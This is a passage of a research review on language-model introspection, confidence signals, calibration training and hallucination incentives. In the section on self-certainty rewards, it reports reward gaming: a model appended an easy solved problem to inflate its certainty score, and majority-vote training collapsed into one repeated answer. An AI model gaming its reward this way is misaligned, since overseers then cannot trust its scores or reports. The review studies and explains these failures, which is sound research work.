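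Here $C_i$ is the confidence in option $i$, and each $\overline{\mathbf{r}}$ is the average of the activations over 25 questions, one set with large margins and the other with small margins. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28% of 500 other questions. Adding the direction to its activations cut this to 7%, and subtracting it raised it to 67%.

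The direction clearly affects whether the model declines, but it may not represent confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built it partly from the model's tendency to decline, and a direction that represented only "choose option 5" (the option to decline) would have a similar effect. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining to the real answers, but that measure includes the probability of declining, which is nearly the same as the outcome. However, the two sets of questions differed more in confidence in the best answer (64% against 29%) than in the probability of declining (12% against 27%), which favours their interpretation.

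In the fourth phase they told the models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence affected its choices about as much as the threshold did. It did not follow the rule exactly. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly

$$T = 1.8 \times \text{confidence} - 98,$$

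in percentage points, whereas a model that obeyed the instruction would have $T$ equal to its confidence. At a confidence of 80%, the formula gives 46%. GPT-4o would therefore decline about half the time even after being told that anything above 46% was enough. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction and needed a reworded one.

The experiment also compared confidence measured from the probabilities of the options with the confidence the model stated when asked about its answer. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models it helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. They take this as a sign of a separate evaluation but accept that it does not prove one. Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted both measures and guided the model's choices, but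 they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

### First-order and second-order confidence

In a first-order account of confidence, the same signal selects an answer and determines the confidence in it. In the second-order account that the cognitive scientists Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw set out in 2017, a partly separate process evaluates the chosen answer and can indicate that it is wrong.

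Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, argue that a first-order signal cannot detect errors under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable next token. Suppose a model gives Lyon a probability of 40%, Marseille 35% and Nice 25%. Greedy decoding picks Lyon, and consulting the same probabilities again can only give the same answer. A separate evaluation of the finished answer might give Marseille 50% and Lyon 20%. Similarly, people can fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggestion is wrong.

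The argument is slightly too strong. In this example, the original probabilities also imply a 60% chance that Lyon is wrong, so a first-order model could reject any answer with a probability below 50%. But such a model would mostly reject its least probable answers, and Gemma 3 27B did not do this.

Gemma answered about 7,200 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. Gemma said yes to 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so a "yes" raised the chance that an answer was right only from 75.5% to about 82%. Gemma rejected few answers, but its rejections were more informative, because about 84% of the rejected answers were wrong.

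Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not help predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence did so fairly well (0.74). A probe on the newline token straight after the answer reached 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of signals from the model's outputs. (Another analysis in the paper gives 0.892 for the probe.) A token's activations can depend only on the text up to that point, so the newline could not reflect the later request to check the answer. Gemma had apparently evaluated the answer before being asked to. Because every answer in this comparison was wrong, these scores measure how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was correct.

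Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this signal. They scrambled the answer, which left Gemma almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the newline alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the newline's activations from an intact prompt had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried the same information. A probe could also predict the verdict from a few later tokens, but restoring their activations recovered nothing, so the model apparently did not use the information there.

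The signal was less helpful for fixing mistakes. When Gemma rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a new one, but only about a third of the new answers were right. The model's outputs did not predict which new answers would be right, and the probe did slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.61.

These results favour a second-order account in Fleming and Daw's sense, since the evaluation can conflict with the process that chose the answer. They do not settle whether the model meets Singh and colleagues' stricter condition. Gemma was even better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own. The evaluation may therefore measure how well any answer fits a question, which need not involve any representation of the model's own states.

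### The Delegate Game

A model asked about itself may only imitate the many introspective texts in its training data. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem with a game modelled on experiments with animals, which cannot report their confidence but can opt out of a difficult test. The model and a simulated teammate first answer 50 questions each, and the model receives feedback on the teammate's answers. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximize their joint score. It never has to state its confidence, but if it can detect its own uncertainty, it should pass the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

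A model might also delegate because a question looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and type of answer. For some models, the controls also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, many of the 17 models still tended not to delegate questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, but the correlations were at most 0.3. Decisions to delegate also correlated with the entropy of the models' earlier answers, at close to 0.5 for the best model.

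The models used whatever signal they had poorly. Several delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Some hardly delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the joint score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

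### Predicting one's own output

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked for a different one, without being shown the earlier answer. A model that could predict its earlier answer would avoid it every time. Many models changed their answers more often than in a neutral version, where the earlier answer had been lost, but at best about half as much as they should have. Only three OpenAI models did so on both sets of questions in a way that random choice, deliberately implausible answers or added noise could not explain.

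*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger set of tests called Introspect-Bench. In one task, a model names a particular word, such as the fifth, of the response it would give, without writing the response first. In another, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. Other models try to predict the same things about it. On average, the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

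This is some evidence of privileged access, but the other models were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on the target model's past behaviour. A model can also predict its answer by computing it internally and reporting the result. Singh and colleagues accept that such self-simulation gives privileged access, but point out that it involves nothing second-order. An experiment by Naphade and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a small model to begin its responses to certain prompts with particular words, and it became better at naming those words when asked what its first word would be. The same learned association could produce both the response and the prediction.

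### Concept injection

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models notice changes to their activations. Lindsey added a pattern associated with a concept to a model's activations, told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that models could sometimes detect and describe the injections. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. False alarms were rare, so the successes were not lucky guesses. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so the experiment meets the condition of privileged access by design.

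Singh and colleagues describe several follow-ups. One reproduced the effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Another trained a related model to detect injections, and it caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms, though such training may create a detector the model previously lacked. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect that something is wrong but cannot reliably identify the concept, and often guess a common word. Macar and colleagues (2026) studied the mechanisms behind detection. Singh and colleagues consider that work a first step towards showing that a separate monitoring process exists.

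### Controls for simpler explanations

Singh and colleagues tested two kinds of evidence for introspection. In the first, models classify their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's activations while the model read short sentences describing actions, some of them unethical, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They split the sentences into two groups by the probe's output, showed the model some sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations.

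But the groups largely match whether the action is wrong, and the model can work that out by reading the sentence. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that its output no longer matched anything in the sentences' meaning. Accuracy then fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label. This is a hard test, since a model might have access to states it uses in its work but not to an arbitrary direction in its activations. A second control provides stronger evidence. Ji-An and colleagues had also grouped sentences by the main direction of variation in the activations. A classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on the input's initial encoding, before any layer had processed it, predicted these groups at least as well as the model did.

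They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) of conflicts between a model's knowledge and a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favoured each answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that saw only the initial encodings of "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%, so predictions this accurate don't require access to the model's internal states. The comparison doesn't prove that the model relied on the same information as the classifier, which learned from 450 questions while the model saw only 30 examples.

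The other kind of evidence was concept injection. Lindsey compared injected trials with untouched ones, so a model that noticed tampering and a model that noticed anything unusual would give the same answers. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt insists that the model is obsessed with a concept such as sushi but nobody changes its activations. They then measured how often models reported an injection when they could choose only between "injection" and "no injection":

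| Model | Untouched | Injected | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |

A model with only these two options might reasonably count the strange prompt as an injection. When Singh and colleagues added a third option for prompt manipulation, none of the models reliably told the two kinds of interference apart. With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B partly distinguished them, reporting an injection on 40% of injected trials and 17% of gaslight trials. But it also labelled 38% of the injected trials as prompt manipulation, and these figures come from the injection layer and strength at which it performed best.

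### Which results the controls affect

The input-only classifiers remove the main reason to think that models can classify their own activations. The gaslight condition weakens the claim that models recognise injections specifically, but models may still notice when their processing is unusual. Singh and colleagues did not test the other positive results, but the same objections apply to them to different degrees.

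| Result | Could the input alone explain it? | Is there a simpler process that would suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying one's own activations | Yes, simple classifiers do as well | Learning a pattern in the text |
| Detecting injected concepts | No, the prompt is the same either way | Detecting anything unusual |
| Declining uncertain questions | Probably only in part | Using the confidence that comes with the answer |
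| Rejecting one's own wrong answers | Possibly | Judging whether an answer fits a question |
| Delegating questions | In part, since surface cues matter | Using the confidence that comes with the answer |
| Predicting one's own output | Less likely, since other models do worse | Computing the answer and reporting it |

The two studies by Kumaran and colleagues would benefit most from an input-only control. The abstention study checked whether the wording of questions predicted when the model declined to answer, but it used a summary that kept only 23% of the variation in wording. The error-detection study compared its probe mainly with the model's own outputs. A classifier given only the question and the answer might also predict which answers Gemma rejects. If it did as well as the probe, the probe's high score would no longer be evidence of privileged access, although the experiment that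 restored activations would still show that the model uses the signal.

There is reasonable evidence that models use internal signals of uncertainty, because changing those signals changes what the models do. The evidence that they represent their own processing as their own is much weaker. The first finding may be enough for an engineer who wants to know whether an agent will stop when it is unsure, but anyone claiming that a model can explain what is happening inside it would need evidence for the second.

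### How a question changes the state

Even a model with access to its states may not report the one the questioner wants to know about. Martorell and Bianchi (*Don't Ask*, 2026) studied eight models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity on responses each model wrote when told to act, for example, happy or sad. During conversations, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9 and compared the rating with the probe's readings before and after the question.

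The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's readings before the question. Even where there was a clear positive relationship, the reading before the question explained 2% of the variation in the rating, while the reading after it explained 14%. The question typically moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations compared with the next ordinary message, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far.

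Steering the model along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings were not arbitrary. However, the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other states in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A rating of interest might therefore depend partly on wellbeing, and on a condition that the question helped to create.

### Steering without monitoring

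The error-detection study covered finished answers, but an agent needs to notice mistakes while it is still working. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters could do this on maths problems. After each step, the models stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, located the first error in each of 2,017 flawed solutions.

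The models' stated confidence barely reflected these errors. It averaged between 95% and almost 100% at the first faulty step, depending on the model. Confidence in the solution so far fell by ten points or more at 9% of Llama's errors and at fewer than 2% of the other models' errors. When Theron compared steps at the same position, stated confidence distinguished faulty from sound work with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

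The models did respond to doubt from outside. Theron cut each solution off after the faulty step, replaced the stated confidence with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. All four models reached the right answer more often with 10%, by 4 to 23 percentage points. When Phi-4 was also told to re-examine its work whenever confidence was below 50%, it recovered in 38.5% of cases with a stated confidence of 10%, compared with 3.5% at 95%. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these models had some control but almost no monitoring.

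False doubt did damage. After a sound step, a stated confidence of 10% led the models to abandon correct work, and in the worst case the share of solutions that ended correctly fell by 23 points. An outside monitor that inserts doubt therefore helps only if enough of its alarms are correct. The share has to exceed

$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{sound}}}{\Delta_{\text{faulty}} + \Delta_{\text{sound}}},$$

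where $\Delta_{\text{faulty}}$ is the gain from inserting doubt after a faulty step and $\Delta_{\text{sound}}$ is the loss from inserting it after a sound one. For Llama without the extra instruction, the gain was 10.2 points and the loss was 13.0, so at least 56% of the alarms would have to be correct.

This does not contradict the finding that Gemma's activations contain an evaluation of its answers, because Theron measured only the percentages that smaller models wrote in the middle of a solution. Gemma's stated confidence was also a much worse predictor of its verdict than its activations were, so a useful signal may exist without appearing in the text. A model's response to a written "10%" is not evidence of introspection either, because the number is part of the input like any other text.

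### Older and newer models

Most of these experiments used models that were no longer the strongest available when the results appeared. One reason is that steering and probes require access to activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. Singh and colleagues therefore could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the original Claude model. They used open models from 2024 and 2025, as did Kumaran and colleagues in both of their activation experiments.

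Tests that need only a model's answers cover somewhat newer systems. The newest models Ackerman tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, and Introspect-Bench includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5.2's predictions of the choices it would make after reasoning matched those choices better than its immediate answers did. None of these experiments tests the strongest models of late 2026.

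It is also unclear whether newer or larger models read their internal states better. Ackerman found that newer models generally used their uncertainty better in the Delegate Game. Martorell and Bianchi found that larger models' ratings matched the state before the question no better than smaller models' ratings did, but their largest model had only 27 billion parameters.

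## Does a model's confidence follow the truth or its own consistency?

If a model's confidence tracks whether its answers are correct, it can avoid most of its mistakes by declining questions when its confidence is low. But if its confidence only tracks whether it would give the same answer again, it will decline questions on which its answers vary and still answer the ones it consistently gets wrong. Correctness and consistency usually go together, because the answers a capable model gives most consistently are mostly right. To find out which one a model's confidence tracks, researchers have to look at questions that it consistently gets wrong.

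### Training models to predict what they know

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know", before proposing an answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then added a small extra output that turns the model's activations at the end of a question into a probability, and trained the whole model on these labels.

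The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on new trivia questions. Its estimates also responded to evidence. It estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the question followed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had not included any such articles.

The ability transferred only partly to other tasks. The table gives the AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

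| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration transferred to new tasks less well than the ability to distinguish questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. On arithmetic, the model trained on trivia ranked questions almost correctly by how likely it was to answer them, but its Brier score was 0.194. Including arithmetic in the training lowered the score to 0.042, where lower is better. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidence estimates were mostly too low.

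To test whether a model was only learning how hard questions are in general, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. They found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

In another experiment, the researchers showed a model one of its own answers and asked for the probability that it was true. On tasks with short answers, the estimates improved when the prompt also listed other answers the model had given. Suppose the model is judging its answer that James Monroe was the third US president, and its five listed guesses include Thomas Jefferson twice and Monroe once. The list gives the model some reason to doubt Monroe, but only by showing how much its own answers agree.

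### Two signals in trained confidence

Yax and colleagues studied what a model learns from this kind of training. As an earlier section reported, the correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for verbal confidence before training and 0.73 for a trained probe. Some of that increase may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of words. An untrained probe gives arbitrary readings, so it could not serve as a baseline.

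The experiments used ten open models, most with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and five sets of multiple-choice questions. The science and arithmetic questions had four or ten options, and the medical questions had four. The models answered without reasoning first. The training target was the model's accuracy on each question, defined as the probability it assigned to the correct option.

Each topic went entirely into either the training set or the test set. In medicine, the test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, the test questions involved multiplying by a one-digit number, while the training questions included addition with one-digit numbers and multiplication by longer numbers. The arithmetic test was therefore much closer to its training data than the medical test was.

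The results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, show the difference this made:

| Test questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the model's confidence was high when it consistently chose the same option, whether that option was right or wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, even though its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

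The same pattern appeared across the ten models. On science and medicine, confidence's correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency, and on arithmetic it was 0.27 higher. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence switched to following consistency. Confidence followed consistency more closely on questions that were further in meaning from the training questions.

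Models learned to match their confidence to their consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this ability did not carry over to the test topics.

Yax and colleagues compare the early signal to first-person knowledge because it depends on how concentrated the model's own answers are, which is information available for any question. They compare the later signal to third-person knowledge. An outsider who had watched the model answer thousands of multiplication questions could also predict how it would do on the next one, but would have learned little about its knowledge of eye diseases.

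Consistency is easy to calculate from a model's output probabilities, so a probe at the end of the network might just be picking up those probabilities. The researchers repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, while accuracy's advantage over consistency on arithmetic shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. The consistency signal is therefore present well before the model produces its output.

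### Why a confident error looks like knowledge

The model in the earlier example gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its entropy is 0.24 bits out of a possible 2, so its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if one of the others is, but its consistency is the same in both cases.

Other measures of self-agreement have the same problem. If the favoured option is wrong and someone samples ten answers, there is a 74% chance that all ten will be the same wrong answer and only about a 10% chance that the correct one will appear. Semantic entropy will usually be zero. A majority vote will almost certainly return the wrong answer, and taking more samples makes this even more likely.

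Training on correct labels does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a model has a consistency of 0.88 on many questions, and its favoured option is correct on 70% of them. Its average accuracy on these questions is

$$0.7 \times 0.97 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.68.$$

If nothing else distinguishes the questions, an estimate of 0.68 for every one gives the lowest squared error. That estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within the group. Separating them requires other information, such as how often the model fails on ophthalmology. Training on similar questions can supply this, which would explain why confidence followed accuracy only near the training data.

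Yax and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may be undetectable from the inside, since a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiment does not establish this, because it used small models and questions that mainly test recall. In the previous section, Gemma's activations predicted which of its own wrong answers it would reject, while its token probabilities did not. Some errors that self-agreement misses may therefore leave traces elsewhere in the network. (A later section discusses the general limits of checking a system from the inside.)

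People may rely on consistency too. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they had perceived followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence tracks its willingness to stand by an answer more closely than it tracks whether the answer is correct. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about a later decision. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to an imaginary user, or to reply "I don't know".

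Four models stated their confidence on two sets of multiple-choice questions, without extended reasoning. Depending on the model and the questions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token probabilities. Stated confidence predicted the models' later decisions better than it predicted correctness. The AUROC for decisions was typically 0.13 higher when models chose from ten labelled levels, and 0.20 higher when they gave a number from 0 to 100. For token probabilities, the typical difference was only 0.02.

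This gap is not conclusive, because if a model commits whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, its confidence will predict its decisions better than it predicts the truth, even if it is a genuine estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but was nearly useless for predicting correctness. Stated confidence also predicted decisions better than it predicted correctness in four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

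Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects an internal readiness to commit. Part of that confidence may also be a mistaken estimate of correctness that influences the decision. Either way, a user who treats stated confidence as the chance that the answer is right will be misled.

In the study, more than 98% of the numerical ratings from Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 Google model, were exactly 100 on a difficult question set called MMLU-Pro. None of the four models answered more than 49.4% of these questions correctly, so Gemma's expected calibration error must have been at least 0.48. Rescaling could do little to make its ratings more informative because nearly all of them were the same.

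### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces overconfidence to how developers train and test models. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce good calibration. If the model gave some group of statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its average predictions of the training text, so training tends to correct the error. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for its outputs.

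Good calibration does not prevent errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained on it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, contrasts these one-off facts with regularities such as grammar, where errors are avoidable. A calibrated model would still spread its probability over many dates when it doesn't know a birthday, which would show that it doesn't know.

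Most tests that developers use to score models reward guessing, because they give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 600 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 400. Guessing raises its expected score to 640 but also produces an expected 360 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

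"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. This scoring is based on the rule in an earlier section for deciding when to answer. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so the model that guesses would score −2,600, while the one that admits when it doesn't know would still score 600. The paper recommends that existing benchmarks adopt this scoring, because if made-up answers were penalized only in a separate test, the other benchmarks would still reward guessing.

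This argument explains why models answer questions they should decline, but it does not fully explain why they also state high confidence in the answers. A reward for correctness alone ignores stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence scores the same as one given with 20%, so nothing in the training pushes stated confidence down.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily destroy a model's information about how likely its answers are to be correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences gave badly calibrated probabilities, but dividing the scores used to compute them by 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on several tests.

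### Rewards for calibrated confidence

If the reward ignores confidence, one solution is to include it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer followed by a confidence $q$, and rewarded it with

$$R = a - (q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

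$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the model earns the most on average by stating the answer's true chance of being right, $p$. This earns $p^2$ on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If $p$ is 60%, for example, the model earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn a perfect 0. The scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. Even combined with the reward for correctness, it would give the same honest attempt −0.07 on average, which is still less than the 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

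Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many answers would be uncertain. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
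|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The scores in the second row are what you would expect from a model that always states 100% confidence. With 63% accuracy, such a model would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5. Rewarding correctness reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA, but apparently only because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

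RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It also reduced the error outside the training domain, but the remaining 0.21 is still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

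RLCR also did not make the model's confidence fully consistent. When a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in all the different answers it gives should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often above 100% on unfamiliar questions, where it still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

A result from Damani and colleagues suggests that their model's confidence reflects more than its consistency, though they did not test whether it followed accuracy or consistency. When they sampled several answers and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than in a simple majority vote. If confidence had reflected only how often an answer came up, weighting the votes would have improved accuracy little.

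Later work has focused on the confidence numbers that models write. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that models use only a handful of values even after calibration training, so many right and wrong answers receive the same confidence. One reason is that varying the number for the same question increases a model's average error. If a model writes 60% half the time and 80% otherwise, its average squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always writes 70%. A model could avoid this extra error by settling on one number for each question and still give different questions different numbers, but in practice many questions share the same number.

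*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty, which is that a model that almost never states 40% confidence has little chance to earn a reward for doing so. The paper therefore adds a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model practises on examples covering the full range of confidence.

Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. They reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and compute

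$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}.$$

This can take any value between 0 and 1, and because it is a smooth function of the network's weights, training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to produce a better number by chance. On maths and code, the method gave better accuracy and calibration than the alternatives tested, including RLCR.

Other variants change what the reward covers. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, a method that trains the reasoning and the confidence separately because the two goals can conflict. All these methods require knowing which training answers are right.

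### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some researchers have tried to do without correct answers by rewarding a model for its own certainty. In 2025 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced Intuitor, which uses as its only reward

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's prediction for token $i$ of its response and $U$ gives every token the same probability. The reward is zero if the model has no preference among tokens and grows as its predictions become more concentrated. In the same year, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards every response that agrees with it.

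Both methods improved accuracy in maths. Intuitor did about as well as training with correct answers, and it transferred better to writing code. It may seem odd that a model can improve without learning anything from outside, but a simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that on 70 out of 100 questions a model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30 it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its accuracy is

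$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 51\%.$$

If training makes the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%. It loses the right answers it sometimes gave to the 30 questions but gains more on the other 70. If the proportions were reversed, the same training would lower its accuracy from 39% to 30%.

Rewarding agreement therefore helps when a model's most common answer is usually right and hurts when it is usually wrong. In this calculation, the model also can't become more accurate than its initial majority vote. Real training can exceed that limit, as Zuo and colleagues found, because training on one question can change the model's answers to others.

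Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding majority answers improved accuracy at first, but performance suddenly collapsed after prolonged training. The reward depends only on agreement, so a model can maximize it by giving the same answer to every question. Zhao and colleagues saw a different exploit when they measured certainty with a fixed copy of the original model. The model in training learned to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of its response, which raised its average certainty. Measuring certainty with the current version of the model prevented this.

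Many of the successes involve Qwen models, and Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found that some of these models improved at maths even when the rewards were random. A gain therefore does not prove that self-certainty was a useful guide. Rewarding certainty also makes low consistency less useful as a warning of errors, because as a model approaches full agreement with itself on every question, its wrong answers become as consistent as its right ones.

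### Hedging words and internal confidence

Chatbot users see phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" more often than percentages. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests whether models use such phrases consistently. If a model reliably used "perhaps" at one level of confidence, users could learn what it meant, even if people use the word differently.

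Liu and Cohan measured the internal confidence behind a sentence by sampling more responses to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 0.8. For each phrase, they averaged the confidence of the sentences that contained it. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions and instructed the models to hedge when uncertain.

The confidence a phrase expressed changed with the task. A phrase's average confidence on one part of a question set predicted the confidence of sentences in another part with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the same average was used to predict confidence on a different question set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

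Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026, had the smallest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, partly because its phrases all had similar averages. This similarity makes prediction easy but also makes the phrases uninformative. The order of its phrases from least to most confident also changed considerably between sets, with an average correlation of 0.32. Most of the other models had correlations of at least 0.68.

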